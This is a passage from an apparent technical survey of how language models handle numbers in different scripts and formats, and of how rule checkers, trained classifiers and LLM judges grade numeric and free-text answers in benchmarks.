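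Misreading the digits explained only part of the errors. In a separate test, the same models converted numbers from these scripts into standard digits with an average accuracy between 77 and 92 percent. The arithmetic prompts also required the answer in the script of the question, so a model could lose a point by misreading the numbers, miscalculating, or failing to write a correct result in an unfamiliar script. Accuracy improved most when the prompt listed which digit each symbol stands for and gave instructions in the matching language.

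Reddy and colleagues also kept the standard digits and changed the punctuation. The number 922,436.38 became 922.436,38, as in much of Europe, or 9,22,436.38, as in India. When the researchers accepted answers in any format, all the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly well. When the answer had to match the format of the question, accuracy fell, and the format that swaps the comma and period was the hardest.

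The value of a number written with separators depends on the local convention. "4.359" is a little over four in the United States and more than four thousand in Germany. In "922.436,38 + 4.359", a reader can tell the convention from the first number, but not from "4.359" alone. The researchers removed 55 expressions that they could not assign consistently to one format, which should have reduced this problem. Without that step, a model that reasonably read such a number in the American way would have been marked wrong.

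Naming the separators in the prompt appears to have helped, which supports the view that models were often unsure of the convention. Reddy and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each condition relates to accuracy. Compared with prompts that accepted any format, requiring the question's format lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 55 percent, but by only about 7 percent when the prompt named the separators. Two solved examples raised the odds above that baseline. Reddy and colleagues describe the effect of naming the separators as negligible, but these estimates suggest otherwise.

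### "Twenty-two" and "22" inside a model

Researchers can test whether a model treats "twenty-two" and "22" as the same number by examining the values it computes while processing text. They often use a probe, a small program trained to read one property from those values. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes on numerals up to 2000. In Llama 3 8B, probes that read each digit separately recovered all the digits of new numerals 91 percent of the time on average. Similar probes for the whole value succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

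Levy and Geva then applied the digit probes, without retraining them, to the words from "zero" to "fifty". At the model's best layer, the probes were correct for 35 of the 51 words (68.6 percent). Guessing would do far worse, so this model must represent "twenty-two" and "22" in partly similar ways. The figure covers only small numbers at that one layer.

Earlier work had difficulty reading whole values partly because of the probes it used. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) designed a probe for the wave-like patterns in number embeddings and recovered the numbers' values almost perfectly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports similar patterns across models of different sizes and families.

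De Varda and colleagues compared words and digits more directly. For each model, they compared a calculation such as 44 + 22 with its opposite, 44 − 22, and found the 1 percent of internal units that did most to push the model from one answer to the other. They did this separately for digits and for words. On average, about a quarter of the units that mattered for digits also mattered for English words, compared with about 14 percent for Spanish and 13 percent for Italian. Two random selections would share about 1 percent. (The paper reports these overlaps as 0.145, 0.078 and 0.069, the number of shared units divided by the number in either group.)

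Models with more overlap were more accurate on English words, with a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models. On individual problems, a model that made little use of its digit units almost always got the answer in words wrong. A model that used them was more likely to be right but still often failed. The researchers also copied activity from one calculation into the other and found that the digit units causally influenced the answers. They have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy.

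A model can give the wrong answer even when its internal states contain the information needed for the right one. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. GPT-4.1 was right 94.2 percent of the time, but seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Probes of those seven models' internal states identified the larger number more than 93 percent of the time.

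The gap is partly due to how the models answered. When the prompt contained a single example, Llama-2-7B nearly always chose the number in the same position as that example's correct answer, and it switched positions when the researchers reversed the example. Adding more examples reduced this tendency. A trained probe can also find information that the model never uses, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model "knew" the answer.

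### What tokenisation explains

A common explanation for these effects is tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens before processing it. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B uses a separate token for each digit. Number words are split differently from digits. An unfamiliar split could plausibly make a number harder for a model to handle, but most of the evidence is indirect.

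Reddy and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when a number took more tokens per digit, even after they controlled for script and operation. They did not vary the tokeniser itself, so something else could explain this association. They also note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did badly with separators, was the only large model they tested that uses one token per digit. But Qwen3 4B also uses one token per digit, and it had the highest accuracy of the small models in that test.

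Deng and colleagues speculate that number words did slightly better in their embedding tests because the words consist of familiar tokens that keep the important information together. They note that accuracy stayed low even with words. Atta-Duncan says the notation study cannot identify tokenisation as a cause, because it did not vary how the models split numbers into tokens.

A better test keeps the number fixed and changes only how its digits are grouped. Reddy and colleagues cite Singh and Strouse, who found that adding commas in the right places improves arithmetic. This is closer to evidence of a cause, though it concerns digits, not words.

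Tokenisation also doesn't determine how a model represents a number. Levy and Geva found digit-by-digit representations in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, although the two models tokenise numbers differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes models that process each digit position separately, even though their tokens hold several digits. None of these studies changed only how a model divides "twenty-two", so it is still a conjecture that tokenisation explains why larger number words are so much harder for the base models.

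## Comparing answers by rule

A checker is a program that compares answers by fixed rules. Checkers take little compute and usually return the same result when rerun, but they handle only the answer forms their programmers planned for. For example, Atta-Duncan's parser rejected ordinary scientific notation.

### From a response to a verdict

Most checkers work in four steps. Suppose a question asks how many apples are left in a bowl, the reference answer is 3, and a model replies, "There were 7 apples and Ben ate 4. Final answer: three."

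The checker first extracts the final answer, "three". It then normalises the answer (rewrites it in a standard form) by turning "three" into "3". Finally, it parses the text "3" as a number and compares that number with the reference.

Extraction is easiest when the prompt specifies where the model should put the answer. Mathematics prompts often call for a box, written as a command in LaTeX, a markup language for formulas. Without a marker, the checker has to use a rule of thumb, such as taking the last number in the response. This works for "7 − 4 = 3" but picks out the wrong number from "There are 3 left, because Ben ate 4." Extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, according to a finding cited in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading.

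A simple checker for the apple question could look like this:

```
number_words = {"zero": "0", "one": "1", "two": "2", "three": "3", ...}

check(response, reference, unit, allow_about):

    # extract
    if response has no "Final answer:", return "no verdict"
    answer = the text after the last "Final answer:"

    # normalise
    put answer in lowercase; trim outer spaces and a final period
    replace each word listed in number_words with its digits
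    if answer begins with "about":
        if allow_about is false, return "wrong"
        delete "about"
    if answer ends with unit, delete unit

    # parse
    value = answer as an exact fraction
    if this fails, return "no verdict"

    # compare
    if value equals reference, return "right"
    otherwise, return "wrong"
```

With "apples" as the unit, it treats five possible answers as follows:

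| Final answer | After normalisation | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 3 | 3 | right |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | right |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 | right |
| 3 apples | 3 | 3 | right |
| about 3 | 3, if the setting allows "about" | 3 | depends on the setting |

The program needs a setting for "about 3" because the right verdict depends on the question. "About 3" is a good answer when asked how many kilometers away a town is, but an odd one when asked how many apples are in a bowl. The program also fails to return a verdict on "twenty-two", which isn't in its list of single number words, and on "3 pears", which a person would mark wrong.

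### Exact match and word overlap

Many benchmarks skip the parsing step and compare the text directly. Exact match accepts an answer only if its text equals the reference after some fixed clean-up. SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, is a well-known example. Its official scoring script (copy on Hugging Face) lowercases both texts, deletes punctuation, drops "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces.

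None of these steps turns a number word into digits, so "three" does not match "3". Deleting punctuation also removes decimal points, so "3.5" becomes "35" and matches a reference answer of 35. It also turns "-3" into "3" and "1/2" into "12".

The script also calculates F1, a score that gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the response's words that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the response, then

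F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the response is "3 apples" and the reference is "3", one of the two words in the response matches, so precision is 1/2. The only word in the reference matches, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67.

VQA's *Results Format Overview* describes a clean-up that suits numbers better. VQA is a benchmark of questions about images, and many of the questions ask for a count. The clean-up keeps decimal points, converts number words to digits, and turns 100,978 into 100978. It also keeps colons, because they often appear in times such as 2:50 pm.

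The table shows how both clean-ups treat the five answers when the reference is "3".

| Answer | SQuAD text | SQuAD exact match | SQuAD F1 | VQA text | Same text as "3" in VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | three | 0 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 3.0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | no |
| 3 apples | 3 apples | 0 | 0.67 | 3 apples | no |
| about 3 | about 3 | 0 | 0.67 | about 3 | no |

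VQA's overview doesn't specify which number words it converts. A fixed list can't include every number, and a converter whose list ended at ten would match "ten" with "10" but not "eleven" with "11".

F1 measures word overlap, so it is a poor substitute for extracting and comparing the numbers in two answers. If the reference is "3", "not 3" and "about 3" both score 0.67. If the reference is "6 sides", the wrong answer "5 sides" scores 0.5 and the right answer "six" scores 0.

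SQuAD's rules make more sense for the task they were written for. Its answers are taken word for word from a passage, so a model that copies "three" will match a reference answer copied from the same place. The script also accepts several reference answers per question and uses the best score, so a benchmark builder could list both "three" and "3". But people who reuse the script for models that answer in their own words would have to list every acceptable form in advance.

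### Comparing values and expressions

"1/2" and "0.5" are written differently, but a checker that parses both as numbers will find them equal. To compare expressions with letters, such as (a + 5)(b + 2) and ab + 2a + 5b + 10, a program can subtract one from the other and simplify. If the result is zero, the two are equal. This is called symbolic comparison, and many checkers do it with SymPy, a free algebra library. Simplification can be slow or fail, so checkers usually set a time limit.

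Decimals are also hard to compare, because 0.33333 is not exactly 1/3. Checkers often use a relative tolerance, which accepts a response if its distance from the reference is a small enough fraction of the reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests a checker that compares the text first, then the numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, and then the expressions with SymPy. This tolerance accepts 0.33333 for 1/3 but rejects 0.333.

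But the same tolerance is too loose for large whole numbers. If the reference is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 differs from it by exactly 0.0001 of the reference, so the checker accepts it. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the checker rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Overall, it accepted 16.0 percent of the off-by-one answers, while the other three checkers in the audit accepted none.

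### Choices that depend on the question

No single tolerance suits every question. Breck and colleagues wanted 1.39 billion to count as 1.4 billion, a difference of about 0.7 percent. A tolerance that wide would also accept 2010 as the year of an event in 2024. A benchmark builder therefore has to set a tolerance for each question, or at least treat measurements separately from counts and years.

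The same answer can also be written in different units. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A checker that deletes units will compare 3 with 180 and reject a correct answer. It will also accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours". Converting both answers to the same unit solves this, but some answers are equivalent only in context. Huang and colleagues note that 0.5π and 90° can be the same answer in a geometry problem.

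A percent sign can mean "divide by 100" or name the unit. If the question is "What percentage of the apples are red?" and the answer key lists "25%", then "25" is correct, but a checker that always converts "25%" to 0.25 will reject it.

The meaning of a date or list can depend on conventions that may not be stated in the text. "3/4/2025" is March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain, and a mathematics parser may treat it as two divisions. "2, 3" and "3, 2" are the same pair of solutions to an equation, but as coordinates they are different points. "1,234" is usually one number but could be a list of two.

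Finally, a question may require its answer in a particular form. If it asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 12/36 is wrong even though it equals 1/3. A checker that compares only values will accept 12/36 anyway, just as it would accept "6" when the hexagon question asks for the number in words.

Popular checkers make these choices differently. Xin measured how often three of them accepted answers in forms that a task might or might not allow. Two are settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library, where one setting looks for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions. The third is a set of text clean-up rules from the DeepSeek-Math project.

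| How the answer appears | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | DeepSeek-Math rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| in a box | 75.1% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| after "The answer is" | 39.6% | 28.2% | 48.9% |
| with a unit after it | 100.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| in scientific notation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| with a percent sign (20 cases) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Xin does not count these rejections as errors. The DeepSeek-Math rules, for instance, only clean up an answer that another program has already extracted from its box. But someone who used the rules without that program would mark every boxed answer wrong.

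### How often checkers reject right answers

A checker can reject a right answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so false acceptances lower it. Recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, so false rejections lower it.

Huang and colleagues measured both for three popular mathematics checkers: Math-Verify, Qwen-Math and Verl. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four datasets and had GPT-4o mark each one against the reference answer. They found that GPT-4o's marks agreed closely with human marks on 1,000 examples.

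All three checkers had precision above 99 percent on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Huang and colleagues report average recall of 86 percent, with a low of 78 percent on Skywork-OR1, a set of difficult problems. Gupta and Joshi, citing the same study, give averages of 86 to 93 percent for mathematics and 35 to 58 percent for general science questions.

These losses are large enough to distort a benchmark. A model that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly will have a reported accuracy of about 63 percent if the checker has 78 percent recall and 99 percent precision.

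The distortion also differs between models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92 percent on the DeepSeek reasoning models, lower than on weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the checkers misjudge. If so, a checker will tend to understate a strong model's lead over a weak one.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked at what the rejected answers had in common. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times and marked the responses with a checker called Prime Verifier. It rejected about 226,000 responses that had put an answer in a box as instructed. Two language models reviewed these rejected responses, and both judged 87,000 (38.5 percent) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found 199 correct.

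False rejections make up over 38 percent of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses, as the abstract of *TinyV* states. The model gave more than a million responses, and less than 9 percent of them were false rejections. The true share could be somewhat higher, because a response counted as a false rejection only if both reviewing models accepted it, and the manual check did not cover responses on which they disagreed.

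Xu and colleagues sorted the false rejections into seven broad classes, with 31 finer ones. These were the three most common:

| Class | What differs | Example of equivalent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language | one answer contains ordinary words | "3 or 5" and "3, 5" |
| Formatting | spaces or separators | "(2,3)" and "( 2 ; 3 )" |
| Notation | the mathematical symbols | "x > 2" and "(2, ∞)" |

A language model assigned the classes, so their order is more reliable than any exact count. Ordinary words caused more trouble than mathematical notation did, even on mathematics problems.

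### Four configurations on the same answers

Xin's audit tested the checkers on rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, instead of on model responses. The rewriting rules preserve an answer's meaning, so any rejection of a rewritten answer is a false rejection. One rule adds a period to the end, and another replaces a LaTeX fraction with the command for the same fraction in larger type.

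| Configuration | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math rules | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8% | about 42% |

The middle column contains Xin's main result, a range from 53.8 to 95.2 percent. Each percentage leaves out the forms outside that configuration's stated scope, so the four percentages are based on different sets of inputs, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The last column adds those forms back, using the counts in the paper. The range is still about 45 points wide, so the conclusion that scores depend heavily on the checker's configuration holds either way.

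The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewrites. Some of this disagreement comes from using the plain setting on LaTeX, which it was not meant to parse. But an evaluator who picks the wrong setting gets no warning, and researchers rarely state in published results which setting they used.

Most of the false rejections were caused by formatting. In the LaTeX setting, 93.0 percent of them came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. Half of all the rewrites were of this kind, which partly explains their large share, but the setting also rejected 37 percent of them, compared with about 3 percent of all the other rewrites combined. It rejected equivalent ways of writing a set at a similar rate, 37.5 percent, but Xin tested only 634 of those.

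The checker that ends with SymPy, by contrast, never rejected an equivalent answer it could parse. All of its failures were on the 12.7 percent of rewrites where it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict. Counting crashes as wrong answers hides this difference, so Xin recommends reporting the share of answers on which a checker reaches a verdict.

The audit shows that a small change in answer form, of the kind a new prompt wording could easily cause, can reverse a verdict. It cannot show how much any model's benchmark score would change, because models do not produce all the tested forms equally often. A model that never ends its boxed answer with a period, for example, loses no points for mishandled periods.

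### Answers in words

Parsing helps little when the answer is a phrase. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) contains 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds for which patients. Models fill in named fields, and every field must match the answer key exactly. Each model answers once without the relevant rule in the prompt and once with it.

In an early version with 25 models, Epstein found 168 cases in which a model was marked wrong both times, and inspected the questions behind most of them. The models had often given the right answer in a different form from the answer key. They wrote "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", "only if clinically necessary" where it had "clinically necessary", and "2–6" with an en dash where it had a hyphen. SQuAD's clean-up would not have made the last pair match, because it deletes hyphens but not en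 dashes.

Epstein converted eleven questions with free-text answer keys into multiple-choice questions, nine of them together, and all 25 models answered those nine again. Cases marked wrong both times fell from 107 to 16 on the nine questions, and every model's unaided score on the benchmark rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Epstein acknowledges that part of this gain may be unrelated to wording, because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it.

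Improving the normalisation to ignore capitals, underscores, types of dash and leading articles would have fixed only 25 of the 107 cases. Most of the others were paraphrases.

Twenty-four questions still have free-text answers. The same clean-up would turn only 20 of their 458 wrong answers into right ones, so Epstein concludes that the remaining penalty for wording is small. That may be too optimistic, because the clean-up missed most of the reworded answers on the converted questions and could be missing them here too.

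A comparison rule can't correct for an error in the answer key. One question asked how long a teenager should keep taking preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, and its key came from a 2017 review that a newer guideline had replaced. Nineteen of 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. Epstein corrected the key in a later release.

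Benchmarks also differ in how they treat replies that a program cannot parse. SQuAD's script scores a missing answer as zero. AusClinBench leaves unreadable replies out of the score, which puts Claude Fable 5 at 82.2 percent instead of 81.0.

### False rejections that look like flips

A false rejection lowers measured accuracy and can also create a flip. Suppose a model gives the right answer to two wordings of a question, and the checker wrongly rejects 14 percent of right answers, the rate implied by Huang and colleagues' average recall. If the two verdicts are independent, the checker will reject exactly one of the two answers 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), and the model will appear to have changed its answer.

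The verdicts probably aren't independent, because an answer that is hard to parse in one response is likely to be hard to parse in the next. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. That correlation would make the rate of false flips about 11 percent. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from a different study and from repeated prompts, not reworded ones.

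If rewording changes the form of the answer, the correlation will be lower and false flips more common. Liu and Meng (2026) found in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* that this often happens. They gave five small models 150 prompts and five rewordings of each, with random sampling turned off. Some of the original prompts asked for only a label or a single choice. When Liu and Meng reworded these, the models often replied in conversational prose, which an exact-match checker marks wrong even if it contains the right answer.

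About 22 percent of the responses to these reworded prompts still contained the right label as a whole word. A checker that searched the whole response for the label could accept them, but it would also accept "The answer is not B" when the right answer is B. According to Liu and Meng, the other roughly 78 percent fell outside the allowed answers entirely. Some of these may have expressed the right answer in other words, as the models did on AusClinBench, so the models didn't necessarily get 78 percent of the questions wrong.

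The type of task predicted whether answers lost the requested format better than the choice of model did. The rewordings may also be part of the cause. If a reworded prompt asks less clearly for a bare label, prose is a reasonable reply. To measure only changes in the substantive answer, a researcher can reword the question and leave the format instruction unchanged.

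## Comparing answers by meaning

When a model answers in ordinary words, a grader has to compare what the answers mean, and whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* defines a candidate answer as equivalent to the reference answer if it leaves out nothing important and adds nothing misleading or superfluous, though it can add useful detail.

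In one of the paper's examples, taken from SQuAD, the question is "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" and the reference answer is "secondary school teachers". A model that replies "secondary school" gives an equivalent answer, because the question already mentions teachers. If the question had been about schools, the two answers would not be equivalent.

The same thing happens with dates. Whether "1960" and "July 4, 1960" agree depends on what the question asks about the US flag.

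| Question | Do "1960" and "July 4, 1960" agree? |
|---|---|
| In what year did the flag get its 50th star? | Yes, both give the year |
| On what date did the flag get its 50th star? | No, "1960" leaves out the day |
| When did the flag get its 50th star? | Perhaps only if "1960" is the reference, because the longer answer adds detail |

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) treat both answers to a "when" question like the last one as valid. Their annotators saw one answer at a time and did not know which answers were references, so they judged whether each answer was correct, not whether it was as informative as the reference. A researcher has to choose between these two tasks before writing instructions for a grader.

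People can apply the equivalence definition fairly consistently. When raters compared SQuAD answers whose text differed from the reference, they judged 55 percent of the pairs equivalent, and two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92 percent of the time.

### A trained classifier

The researchers behind that definition used 9,090 of the rated pairs to train BERT matching (BEM), a classifier built on BERT. It works in three steps:

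1. It reads the candidate, the reference and the question as one text, with markers between them.
2. It calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the two answers are to be equivalent.
3. It accepts the candidate if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5.

On new pairs, BEM agreed with the raters 89.7 percent of the time. The word-overlap score F1 agreed 76.0 percent of the time with a threshold of 0.5, and 82.9 percent with a threshold tuned on the training data. The researchers had removed the pairs that matched exactly, so exact match rejected every remaining pair and agreed with the raters 54.7 percent of the time.

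BEM's error rate of about 10 percent therefore applies only to the harder pairs. Most SQuAD answers match a reference exactly, so BEM's score for the whole benchmark was close to the human score. XLNet's accuracy, for example, was 88.6 percent by exact match, 96.0 percent by BEM and 96.7 percent by human rating.

Giving BEM the question raised its accuracy on XLNet's answers only from 89.3 to 90.7 percent. Pairs that nobody can judge without the question, such as "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", may be uncommon in SQuAD. They could be more common in a benchmark with shorter answers.

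BEM was trained only on short answers copied from a passage. In a small experiment, *Tomayto, Tomahto* found that BEM generally accepted answers in which a model had added a more specific detail, such as a middle name or an exact date, even though the detail could be false.

### Grouping answers by two-way entailment

A researcher can also compare answers without a reference. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning by checking entailment in both directions, as Faghih and colleagues did for paraphrases:

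1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. An entailment model reads pairs of answers together with the question, so that "six" is understood as "A hexagon has six sides".
3. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other.
4. A formula turns the sizes of the groups into a score.

In a simple version of the formula, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the entropy is

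H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose the answers to the hexagon question are "six", "6", "It has 6 sides" and "5". Grouping them by text gives four groups of one, with an entropy of 2 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives a group of three and a group of one, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The lower figure better describes the model, which gave the same number three times out of four.

Two-way entailment is stricter than answer equivalence. "July 4, 1960" entails "1960", but "1960" does not entail "July 4, 1960", so the two go into different groups even when the question asks only for the year. Requiring only that the candidate entail the reference would be closer to answer equivalence because it allows extra detail, but it would also allow irrelevant detail, which the definition of equivalence excludes.

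### Groups that depend on the order of the answers

Grouping assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Two-way entailment in logic always follows this rule, but a grader compares each pair separately, so its decisions may break it. Suppose three answers to a question about the distance to a town are "3.9 km" (A), "about 4 km" (B) and "4.1 km" (C). A grader that allows for rounding could reasonably match A with B and B with C, but treat A and C as different measurements.

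A common shortcut is to compare each new answer only with the first member of each group. The result then depends on which answer comes first:

| Order of the answers | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B; C | 2 |
| B, A, C | A, B and C | 1 |
| C, B, A | C and B; A | 2 |

The model gave the same three answers each time, but it looks perfectly consistent in one row and inconsistent in the others. Comparing every pair shows that B matches both A and C, which the grader called different, but it doesn't settle how to group them. If one match is enough to join a group, all three answers end up together. If every pair in a group must match, B could go with either A or C. It is safer to decide beforehand how much rounding the question allows, or to report the share of pairs that match instead of forming groups.

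### A judge with a reference answer

A judge is a language model that decides whether a response agrees with a reference. The usual procedure is short:

1. A program inserts the question, the reference and the response into a fixed set of instructions.
2. The judge writes a verdict, sometimes after some reasoning.
3. The program reads the verdict and marks the response right or wrong.

Kamalloo and colleagues used a prompt consisting of the question, the reference, the candidate and "Is candidate correct?" In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) specifically for judging. It compares a short answer, already extracted from the response, with the reference and writes out its reasoning before concluding true or false.

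A judge can use knowledge that isn't in either answer. One question in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues asked for an earlier name of Beijing. The reference answer was "Peking", and a system answered "Jicheng". No rule about spelling or word overlap could connect the two, but a judge might know that both are former names of the city.

### Comparing with a reference or with another response

The Beijing example also shows that two responses can both agree with a reference without agreeing with each other. If a model answers "Peking" to one wording and "Jicheng" to another, a good judge should mark both correct. But a researcher measuring consistency has to either count them as different answers or leave the question out, as Elazar and colleagues did with relations with several right answers.

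Checking each response against a reference answer doesn't show whether two wrong responses match. If the reference is "six", then "five" and "seven" are both marked wrong, even though they differ from each other. To find out how often a model repeats the same mistake, a researcher has to compare the responses directly.

A grader that works well with references may be bad at comparing two responses. Every pair in BEM's training data included a reference answer, so it never learned to compare two wrong answers. It also learned to treat the two answers differently, because a candidate may add detail that the reference lacks. A symmetric version of BEM agreed with raters on 84.6 percent of the test pairs, compared with 89.7 percent for the original. Those pairs also included references, so the result doesn't show how well the symmetric version would compare two responses.

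Comparing responses with each other also creates more chances for error than comparing each one with a reference. Ten responses require 45 comparisons instead of 10. If the grader has a 2 percent chance of error on each comparison, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 45 is wrong is about 60 percent.

### Where exact match failed and judges helped

Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 question-answering systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions that people typed into a search engine. Two of the researchers marked the answers, using a search engine when needed, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected.

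Of these, 50.3 percent had the same meaning as a reference answer. Some used another form of a name, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", and others gave the reference answer inside a full sentence. Another 20.6 percent were answers to questions that had several acceptable answers, and 15.0 percent were more or less specific than the reference. Many of the rest came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

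Judges corrected most of these errors. BEM still rejected 217 of the 493 answers, InstructGPT (an OpenAI model from 2022) rejected 149, and GPT-4 rejected 137. The judges did well when an answer meant the same as the reference, but had more trouble with lists. When the reference was wrong, they did about as badly as exact match.

All three judges also accepted some false answers. When given only the question, InstructGPT often wrote long answers with unsupported details. People marked 86 of its answers wrong, and 47 of those contained claims the researchers could not trace to evidence. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM 18 and GPT-4 9. The InstructGPT judge was marking its own model's answers, so it may have treated the same false claims as true.

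These errors were large enough to reverse the measured effect of a prompt. The researchers ran InstructGPT once with only the question, and once with 64 question-and-answer examples before it.

| Grader | Question only | With 64 examples | Apparent effect of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6% | 33.9% | +21.3 points |
| BEM | 63.5% | 59.5% | −4.0 points |
| InstructGPT as judge | 77.1% | 67.8% | −9.3 points |
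| People | 71.4% | 75.8% | +4.4 points |

Under exact match, the examples nearly tripled the model's measured accuracy. Accuracy fell under both automatic alternatives, but rose slightly, by about 13 questions, when people graded the answers. The examples probably taught the model to give shorter answers, which exact match could mark as correct and which had less room for false details. The models are old, and today's judges should know more facts, but the table clearly shows how a grader's errors can look like an effect of the prompt.

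### Rule checkers and judges on the same answers

For mathematics, a checker can be much more accurate than a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the errors each made on 500 responses to MATH-500 problems.

| Grader | False rejections | False acceptances | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 | 52 (10.4%) |
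| Language model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) | 249 (49.8%) |

The language model was wrong about half the time, no better than a coin toss. The table gives percentages of all 500 responses, but only wrong responses can be false acceptances, so the language model must have accepted more than 33.6 percent of the wrong responses.

This error rate is not a good estimate for judges in general. The paper describes the judge's input as the problem and the model's solution, without mentioning a reference answer. A judge without a reference has to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than comparing two answers. The paper doesn't describe any human marking of these responses. The verdicts treated as correct seem to come from Math-Verify, one of the checkers discussed earlier, so the 168 could include right answers that Math-Verify failed to recognise.

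Another result in the same paper is far more favorable to judges. Cai and colleagues report that, among answers a rule checker had rejected, a small judge called TinyV, built to catch false rejections, accepted 93 percent of the right ones and 3 percent of the wrong ones. At that rate, it would accept about 15 of 500 wrong answers. Much of the difference between the two results may come from the type of response and the information given to the judge. Some judges also accept responses that contain no answer, so the share of unfinished or malformed responses in the sample can change the error rate considerably.

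Outside mathematics, fixed rules seem to reject far more answers. Ma and colleagues collected about 50,000 answers to questions in subjects including physics, chemistry and finance, all of which Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had accepted. A checker based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2 percent of them, and the trained judge accepted 78.7 percent. The gap was especially large for lists and free text, and for subjects such as physics and engineering. It was smaller for economics, where more of the questions were multiple choice.

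The checker rejected one answer of "4.9 N·m" for the work done in pushing a box, where the reference was "4.9 J". A newton-meter of work is a joule, so the answer is right. For a torque, however, the usual unit is the newton-meter, and a strict teacher might reject "4.9 J".

These two percentages don't show which grader is more accurate. The sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 100 percent, and the test can't detect when a grader wrongly accepts an answer Gemini rejected. Gemini's verdicts may also be wrong. The judge was trained on those verdicts, so it probably repeats some of Gemini's mistakes and gets credit for them. The checker's low score is better evidence that it rejects correct answers, since Gemini is unlikely to have been wrong about more than three quarters of the answers it accepted.

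Both papers also used the graders to train models by reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics, and all four had lower average scores when rewarded by a judge alone than by a rule checker. Ma and colleagues trained on more subjects and found a small advantage for their judge, 60.1 percent compared with 58.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Training tests a grader only indirectly, but these results fit the view that rules work better for mathematics and judges for more varied answers.

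A researcher can also combine the two by sending only the checker's rejections to a judge. Suppose 600 of 1,000 responses are right, and the checker rejects 14 percent of the right answers (84) and accepts no wrong ones. Measured accuracy is then 51.6 percent. If a judge with TinyV's reported error rates reviews the rejections, it will accept about 78 of the 84 right answers and 12 wrong ones, raising measured accuracy to 60.6 percent. Wrong verdicts fall from 84 to about 18.

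### The wording of the judge's instructions

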